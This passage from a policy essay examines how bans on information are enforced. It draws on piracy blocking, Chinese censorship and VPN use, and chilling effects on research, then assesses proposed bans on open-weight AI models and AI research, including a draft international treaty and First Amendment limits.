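Cyberlockers store pirated files on their own servers, while torrent sites help users download files from each other. Many of the sites blocked in 2013 were lists of links to cyberlockers, so blocking them made the files harder to find. Danaher and colleagues conclude that people used cyberlockers less because of the trouble of finding and learning to use a new site. Greater fear of the law should have reduced visits to torrent sites as well, but those visits did not fall.

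The increase in legal viewing was small. After the 2014 blocks, affected users visited paid sites about 2.4 times a month, and the blocks accounted for roughly one of those visits every four to six months. The study followed people for only three months after each wave of blocks, so some may later have found new piracy sites. The research group behind it receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, though the researchers say they worked without outside control. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier analysis of the 2014 blocks by Smith, Danaher and Telang, suggested that the returns from blocking may diminish as the remaining pirates become more dispersed or less willing to pay.

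The 122 people who had visited the blocked sites most often went from an average of about 264 visits a month to piracy sites of all kinds before the 2014 blocks to 78 afterwards. Some of this drop would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for unusually heavy use tend to return to more normal levels.

Other piracy studies suggest that the effect of enforcement depends on what authorities remove and how long they keep enforcing the law. Digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5% after the American government shut down Megaupload, which stored pirated files. When German authorities closed Kino.to, which mostly linked to files stored elsewhere, new sites replaced it. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales returned to normal once enforcement weakened.

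### Censorship by inconvenience

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that the Chinese government also relies on inconvenience. Her 2017 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* divides the government's methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they say. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, as the Great Firewall does by blocking foreign websites. Flooding buries unwelcome news under distractions, including an estimated 448 million social media posts a year by government workers.

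The Chinese government uses fear mainly against journalists, activists and people with large online followings. For almost everyone else, censorship works by making information less convenient to get. Only about 3% to 5% of urban residents reported using a VPN, although VPNs were cheap and ordinary users were rarely punished. In surveys, people who knew about VPNs but did not use one commonly said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts told Farrell that internet users are mostly impatient, so small differences in convenience can greatly affect what they read.

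Making information harder to get most strongly deters the people who want it least. People who got past the firewall were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than those who did not.

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people can get around China's firewall easily and for free. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used tools to get around the firewall. They randomly gave some of the others a free 18-month subscription to a fast VPN service, and encouraged some of those students to read foreign news. The service recorded which foreign websites the students visited.

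Free access alone had almost no effect on the students' news reading. Only 55% of the students who received just the VPN subscription activated it, and fewer than 5% of the active users in this group regularly read foreign news sites. When students won a subscription to a Chinese video service, 86% activated it within a week, so ignoring free offers does not explain the low VPN activation rate.

For the first two months, the researchers encouraged students with newsletters about foreign news outlets, which made little difference. For the next two months, they paid students $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes based on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students began reading it and continued after the payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew their access. They had also become more sceptical of the Chinese government.

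These results show why a ban's effect is hard to estimate. If most people would ignore the material even without a ban, the number who never look at it overstates the ban's effect. But long censorship can itself reduce demand, since the students valued foreign news more after reading it. The sample was unusual because the students were elite, and about a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey.

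### When a ban teaches people to evade it

A sudden ban on something popular can make people better at evasion. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Roberts and her colleague William Hobbs studied the effects using posts that users had tagged with their location. After the block, the number of people in their sample posting from mainland China each day fell by nearly half, from 6,368 to 3,376.

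Most of those who stayed needed a VPN. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Once people had a VPN, they could reach other blocked sites too. Twitter sign-ups in China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, rose sharply.

These users mostly wanted to keep using Instagram, not to protest against censorship or seek out forbidden material, which they came across by accident. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found that a crisis can have a similar effect.

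Evasion is most likely when a ban is sudden, the material has no good substitute and users face little risk of punishment. A ban on something that many harmless people use every day is therefore more likely to spread evasion tools than a ban on something few people want. The government can respond by attacking the tools. VPN users in China reported growing disruption in the months after China blocked Instagram.

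### Why the results may not apply to catastrophic misuse

Studies of piracy and censorship measure what happens to typical users, but a catastrophe may depend on a few unusual ones. Hypothetically, suppose 10,000 people a year look for a banned set of instructions, and 20 of them are far more determined than the rest. The ban could stop 95% of all seekers but only 2 of those 20.

The ban stops 9,498 of the other 9,980 seekers, or about 95.2%. If *s* is the share of the total danger that comes from the 20, then

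share of harm prevented = 0.952 × (1 − *s*) + 0.10 × *s*.

| Share of the danger from the 20 most determined | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 0.2% (everyone is equally dangerous) | 95% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 100% | 10% |

The same ban can therefore prevent almost all of the harm or very little of it. Abuse images are close to the first row, because every act of distribution harms the child shown. Instructions for starting a pandemic would be close to the last, because most people who saw them would never try to follow them. Preventing 10% of the harm could still matter a great deal if the harm were large enough. If the 20 would otherwise kill an average of 1,000 people a year, preventing 10% of those deaths would save 100 lives a year.

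Determined people are harder to stop for several reasons. Someone planning a massacre has no legal substitute for the banned material, unlike a film fan who can buy a film they can't find pirated. They may also be willing to search for months, and the expected penalty for possessing a document matters little to someone who is prepared to die. A single success may be enough to cause the whole disaster, or to put the file back online for everyone else.

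However, small obstacles sometimes stop determined people who lack skill or patience. In 1998 Britain limited the number of paracetamol tablets in a pack, although anyone could still buy several packs from different shops. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales were 43% lower than expected in the 11 years after the limit. The comparison is imperfect because many people who poison themselves act on impulse, while a mass attack usually takes planning. But a would-be attacker who is impulsive or barely competent might also give up.

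A ban can also make dangerous people easier to find. In the example, the 20 dangerous people are 0.2% of all seekers before the ban, but the 18 who get through are 3.6% of those who remain. Investigators who could see the remaining seekers would have far fewer harmless people to rule out. Someone who cannot find instructions alone may also have to ask strangers, one of whom may be an undercover agent. People who offer to teach face the same risk, as Jarrett Smith did when he dealt with an undercover agent. This advantage disappears if the ban drives everyone to private tools that investigators cannot monitor.

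Even a good study of average users could not settle how a ban affects the most dangerous ones. If 0.2% of participants were that dangerous, the British data for 2014 would include about 49 of them among 24,620 people, and Chen and Yang's sample of students would include about four. Researchers would also have no reliable way to identify them.

### Lawful work that people give up

If only the 20 are dangerous, the ban in the example turns away 9,498 harmless people to stop two dangerous ones. Many would lose only the chance to satisfy their curiosity, but others might need the information for medicine, journalism or safety research. Some people the ban doesn't cover will hold back too, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 for Americans was an extreme case of such over-compliance.

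*Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), examined whether people were deterred from reading about terrorism on Wikipedia after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Penney analyzed monthly views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. All of the articles were legal to read.

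Penney used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then looking for a break between them. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the disclosures, depending on the calculation, and an upward trend became a downward one. He took this as evidence of both an immediate and a lasting chilling effect.

The main objection to this conclusion is that interest in terrorism depends heavily on the news. Fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 both drew readers to these subjects shortly before the disclosures, so some of the later fall may have been fading interest. The public page counts then also left out visits to Wikipedia's mobile site, which were growing. Penney set aside the article on Hamas as an outlier and compared the terrorism articles with articles on other subjects. These checks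 answer part of the objection, but they cannot remove every effect of the news on the terrorism articles.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, supports his conclusion with data on Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get someone into trouble with the American government. The study is useful because it covers a different website and a wider range of subjects, but it concerns the same event.

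Monitoring does not always have this effect. Chen and Yang told their students that the VPN service logged their activity, but promised to keep the records anonymous. About 77% of the men and 62% of the women who used the service still visited pornographic sites at least once. The students may have trusted that promise, or may not have expected punishment for viewing pornography, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do if they feared a terrorism charge.

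Security research provides more direct evidence that people withhold useful work. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had broken HDCP, a system that protects digital video signals, but he refused to publish his results because he feared liability under the American law against breaking copy protection. In 2005 Alex Halderman and Edward Felten found that some Sony BMG music discs installed software that exposed customers' computers to attack. They delayed publication for about a month while they consulted lawyers. Customers kept using the discs during that time without knowing about the danger, and another researcher revealed the problem before Halderman and Felten did.

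A 2016 survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, suggests that these were not isolated cases. About 60% of the security researchers who responded said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. Respondents volunteered and were asked what they might do, so the survey does not show how many flaws stayed secret. That number is hard to measure by any method because researchers who keep quiet about a flaw rarely say that they have done so.

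Withholding a flaw from the public can also be beneficial, since criminals may exploit a published flaw before the manufacturer fixes it. Withholding is most clearly harmful when the researcher doesn't tell the manufacturer either, because criminals may find the same flaw while nobody is working on a repair.

### Letting officials choose whom to punish

If many people violate a ban and officials punish only a few, who is punished may depend more on the officials' choice than on the violation. Robert Jackson, then the US Attorney General, warned federal prosecutors about this in 1940. He said the law contained so many crimes that a prosecutor could probably find a technical violation by almost anyone. He saw a danger that prosecutors would pick a person they disliked and then search for an offence.

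The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a legal system fails its citizens if officials' actions do not match the published rules, because people can no longer use the rules to plan their lives. When a broad ban is rarely enforced, cautious people give up lawful or tolerated work that bolder people continue to do.

China's censorship laws cover vague categories such as information that "harms the interest of the nation", and Roberts says that in practice the government uses them selectively against prominent people. Independent courts and a freer press make such abuse harder in democracies, but British law on terrorist manuals also covers many more people than prosecutors charge.

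American courts can stop discriminatory enforcement, but proving it is difficult. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court ruled for Chinese laundry owners in San Francisco, where officials had refused permits to about 200 Chinese applicants but granted them to all but one of about 80 others. The pattern was obvious because every owner had applied for a permit. People who violate a ban on information do not apply for anything, so a defendant usually cannot show how many similar people the authorities left alone. The discriminatory effect that *Wayte* requires is therefore especially hard to prove.

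Defenders of prosecutorial discretion reply that it corrects laws that are too broad. Legislators cannot foresee every harmless case, and a prosecutor who charged every student who had a bomb manual would cause more injustice than one who used judgment. A precise exemption might also protect people with bad intentions, who could arrange to fit its terms.

This reply is strongest for cases nobody could have predicted. It is weaker when the same harmless group violates the law every year, because legislators know enough to write an exemption. Discretion also protects people only after officials have noticed them. A researcher may avoid prosecution but still spend months under investigation, without her computers.

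Publishing the enforcement policy is a partial remedy. Kenneth Culp Davis argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that officials should state openly how they use their discretion, so that others can hold them to it. In Britain, Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, wanted to know whether her husband would face prosecution if he helped her travel abroad to end her life. In 2009 the House of Lords ordered the Director of Public Prosecutions to publish the factors that would guide such decisions. The 2010 policy left assisting a suicide illegal but gave people a better idea of when to expect a charge.

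A drawback of publishing an enforcement policy is that would-be violators learn what they can get away with. In a 1984 article, *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen described an imaginary society in which the public hears only the strict rule and officials hear only the lenient instructions for applying it. The strict rule would deter people, and the instructions would keep punishments fair. In reality, this separation is hard to maintain, and it depends on keeping people ignorant of how the government treats them. It also would not help a researcher who obeys the strict rule and abandons useful work.

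A published enforcement policy is also reliable only if officials follow it. In 1999 Congress banned the commercial sale of depictions of animal cruelty, with an exception for material of serious value. When President Clinton signed the law, he announced that the Justice Department would use it only against depictions designed to appeal to a sexual interest. Under the next president, prosecutors charged Robert Stevens with selling videos of dogfights, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

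The Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) because it covered too much protected speech, possibly including hunting videos. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court said this promise could not save an unconstitutional law and noted that prosecutors had already gone beyond Clinton's policy. That December, Congress passed a narrower ban, limited to obscene videos of people crushing or otherwise torturing animals.

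## How proposed bans on open weights and AI research would be enforced

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, have drafted a treaty that would outlaw some AI research worldwide. Other proposals would make certain research secret, require a licence to publish model weights, or ban open-weight models. Governments could probably enforce a licence rule against the few companies that train the most capable models. They would have much less success controlling weights that people have already copied or ideas that fit in a few pages.

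### The draft treaty's limits on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition against superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

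These limits would not be enough alone, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. The treaty therefore also restricts research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or evade the thresholds
- the manufacture of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

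Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

A new international body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. In an urgent case, the body's director-general could change the boundary immediately for 30 days, which could prohibit experiments already under way. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto.

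Each country would set up an agency to find violations by keeping in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and to penalise those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Inspectors would also compare the code for monitored training runs with a list of approved techniques, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research.

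Enforcing a ban on AI research could mean monitoring thousands of people or millions, depending on whom officials include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions more, possibly tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI.

The paper predicts that most researchers would comply because they "want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". Governments could begin by cutting off funding and publication, which would push the work outside accepted norms. They could also offer researchers other jobs, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

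This is plausible for most researchers, since American nuclear secrecy also works largely through people's jobs. But AI researchers agree less about the danger than the physicists who withheld their papers in 1940 did. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Many of the other respondents would presumably still obey a law they thought unnecessary.

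Even very high compliance might not be enough. If 99% of the 5,000 company researchers obeyed, 50 would not, and the head of an Amazon AI laboratory has said there are fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing power to build a leading model. Fifty scattered violators could do little without chips, so the treaty also requires governments to monitor large chip clusters. But the violators could still develop a better method and pass it on, and the authors acknowledge that a few people pursuing a different approach to AI might need only ordinary hardware.

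### Why American courts might treat weights and algorithms differently

Mark and Scher examine two policies that the United States could adopt alone. Under the first, which they call approval regulation, a developer would need a licence to train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it. They compare this to the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The second would classify sensitive AI research, on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty, so these proposals are not independent of it.

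Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI but not the resulting weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable code, discuss them with each other and learn them in graduate courses, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, which the *Bernstein* panel did not protect.

The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files five months later gives this view some support, because the court's test considers how people use code and what it communicates. Most people download weights to run the model, but a scientist who publishes them so that colleagues can study how the model works would have a better claim to First Amendment protection. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether even ordinary software is speech. In October 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle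 2026) still described the status of weights as unclear.

A ban on weights might face a First Amendment challenge even if weights are not speech, because a model's answers may be speech. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what AI may output. Mark and Scher also expect courts to treat text that people produce with a language model as the users' own speech and protect it. A developer could argue that a ban on its model restricts what those users can write and read.

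Research classification would be the hardest policy to defend. The government would have to meet the same strict test for prior restraints as in the *Progressive* case, and in September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the evidence about nuclear weapons. Licensing has better prospects. Even if it restricts speech, they say, courts can accept it with four safeguards:

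- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, whether or not weights count as speech. This seems prudent, because a court that later decided weights were speech would have less reason to strike down the whole system. The encryption rules of the 1990s and the Commerce Department's June 2026 letters to Anthropic both lacked some of these protections.

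Either policy would probably need a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no agency with such permission to regulate AI capabilities in general. A treaty would not remove the free speech limits, because treaties are subject to the Constitution.

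### The arguments over a general ban on open weights

Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, and OpenAI and Google signed it within days, after people noticed their absence. Anthropic had not signed by late July, though it said it opposed a ban. Masnick, a critic of such restrictions, argues that the limits Anthropic did want would take away what makes open models good. None of these companies is neutral. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones.

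The main argument for a ban on open weights is that publication is permanent. If officials wrongly delay a harmless model, its developer can publish it later, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it has been published. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly in 2016 about files for 3D-printing guns. Developers also cannot see what people do with published weights.

Opponents reply that a ban would move use to unsupervised places. If the main hosting sites dropped a model, people could get it from file-sharing networks, where it is harder to warn them about flaws or remove tampered versions. Supporters can reply that most people would settle for a permitted model, as the studies of piracy and Chinese censorship suggest, though the most dangerous users might not.

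A stronger objection is that a ban on American releases could push users towards foreign models with weaker safeguards. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI and says independent tests found their models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. Such a ban would also have little effect on the most advanced American models, since the leading companies already keep theirs private.

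Supporters could answer that even a short delay is useful. If Chinese open models stayed several months behind American ones, keeping American weights private would give software companies time to fix flaws before anyone could download a model able to exploit them. The delay would grow if China's draft export controls led to fewer releases there.

A ban could also take tools away from defenders. Security teams and academics can inspect an open model, alter it and run it on confidential data without sending that data to an outside company. An exemption could protect some of them, as Britain's does for organisations that test image generators. But officials find it easier to approve a large bank than a volunteer who maintains free software, and attackers would use open models without seeking approval.

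*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) raises another issue, digital sovereignty, which is a country's control over the technology it depends on. A government that runs an open model on its own servers does not have to worry about a letter like the one that shut down Fable.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade instead of a ban. AI companies would get protection from antitrust law so they could cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A company that turned down the offer could still publish its models without an evaluation.

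The objections are strongest against an American ban on all open weights, which would cover many harmless models and leave Chinese models available abroad. They are weaker against licensing only models clearly more capable than anything already public, because users would not yet have a foreign substitute.

### The enforcement each proposal would probably get

The table applies five of the factors from the earlier comparison. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

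| | Licence to publish new weights | Ban on weights already copied | American research classification | Treaty's research ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Easy once someone publishes | Easy on public sites, hard on private machines | Easy in journals, hard in private | Somewhat better, with auditors and interviews |
| Holders | Few | Too many to count | Thousands | Thousands in each of the leading countries |
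| Recall | Not needed before release | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Foreign supply | Large | Large | Large | Small if nearly every country joins |
| American legal limits | Moderate | Moderate | Severe | Severe |
| Likely enforcement | Nearly full against known developers | Removal by large hosts, little action against private users | Strict on employees, rare against outsiders | Strict on known researchers, weak against small secret groups |
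| Confidence | Fairly high | High | Moderate | Low |

**Weights not yet released.** Officials know who trains the largest models, and these companies have staff, customers and chips to lose. Most would probably apply for a licence and accept a refusal, as software firms did under the encryption rules, so there would be few prosecutions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can work at the right chokepoints. Compliance is less certain from companies whose whole business is publishing weights, because they might move abroad. The main gaps would be theft, foreign developers and models that fall just below the threshold.

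Scher and colleagues concede that governments could not stop people from using models that are already public. They think governments could still prevent large modifications, and their proposed treaty would limit further training of older models to 10^23 operations. But the treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. By their figures, such a cluster performs 10^22 operations in about a week, so it would reach the limit in about ten weeks. Removing a model's safeguards probably takes far less computing, so the limit would do more to stop people from improving old models than from misusing them.

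The size of the largest models would help enforcement for a while. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the size of one version of Qwen 3.8, takes up 1,200 gigabytes even if each parameter is compressed to half a byte. That would barely fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Most people who wanted to use such a model would have to rent it from a cloud company. Officials could order those companies to drop it, but that wouldn't stop people from running smaller models on their own hardware.

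Hosting sites could use hashes to find exact copies of a banned model, but not copies that had been trained further, because training changes the file and its hash. Prosecutors would probably charge a few people who defied the ban publicly or used a banned model for another crime. Private users would mostly avoid charges because nobody could see what they were running. A small business that openly ran a banned model would better show whether officials tolerate violations, since they could find it and might still decide it was not worth the trouble.

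A new training method may be short enough to explain in a few pages, and another researcher may discover it independently. Contracts and security clearances could restrict what laboratory employees disclose, as they do in nuclear work, but they would not bind outsiders. Prosecuting an outsider would draw attention to the idea and risk a ruling against the law, as in *The Progressive* case. Researchers in neighbouring fields would probably avoid legal work too, especially if officials could change what was banned at short notice.

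The treaty would improve on national secrecy by reducing supply from abroad, but only if the United States and China kept cooperating. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They consider a single violation involving superintelligence much more dangerous, so a level of enforcement considered successful for nuclear weapons could be inadequate for superintelligence.

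### How falling training costs would weaken enforcement

A 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use suggests that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, the operations needed after *t* years to match a model that takes 10^24 today would be

10^24 / 3^*t*.

The last column below shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need, using the authors' assumptions about its speed.

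| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

After about 4.2 years, the requirement would fall below 10^22, and anyone could train such a model without approval. This would take about 6.6 years if the requirement halved each year, and two years if it fell to a tenth each year. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

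Rules could quickly become outdated. Mark and Scher describe an American rulemaking process with two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a comment period that often lasts 60 days. These steps can take about eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule, and the computing requirement could fall by about half in that time. Congress could exempt an AI agency from some of these steps.

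As costs fell, the number of possible developers would grow, and officials would lose the chokepoint that makes licensing enforceable. Controls on new weights would then resemble Britain's enforcement against terrorist manuals, in which prosecutors charge a few of many possible violators. The treaty's research ban is meant to prevent this by slowing improvements in methods. Controlling weights in the long term would therefore depend on controlling ideas, which is much harder.

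Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but each reduction would bring more people and smaller machines under surveillance. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They are unsure whether governments could monitor those computers, and they think doing so would be wrong.
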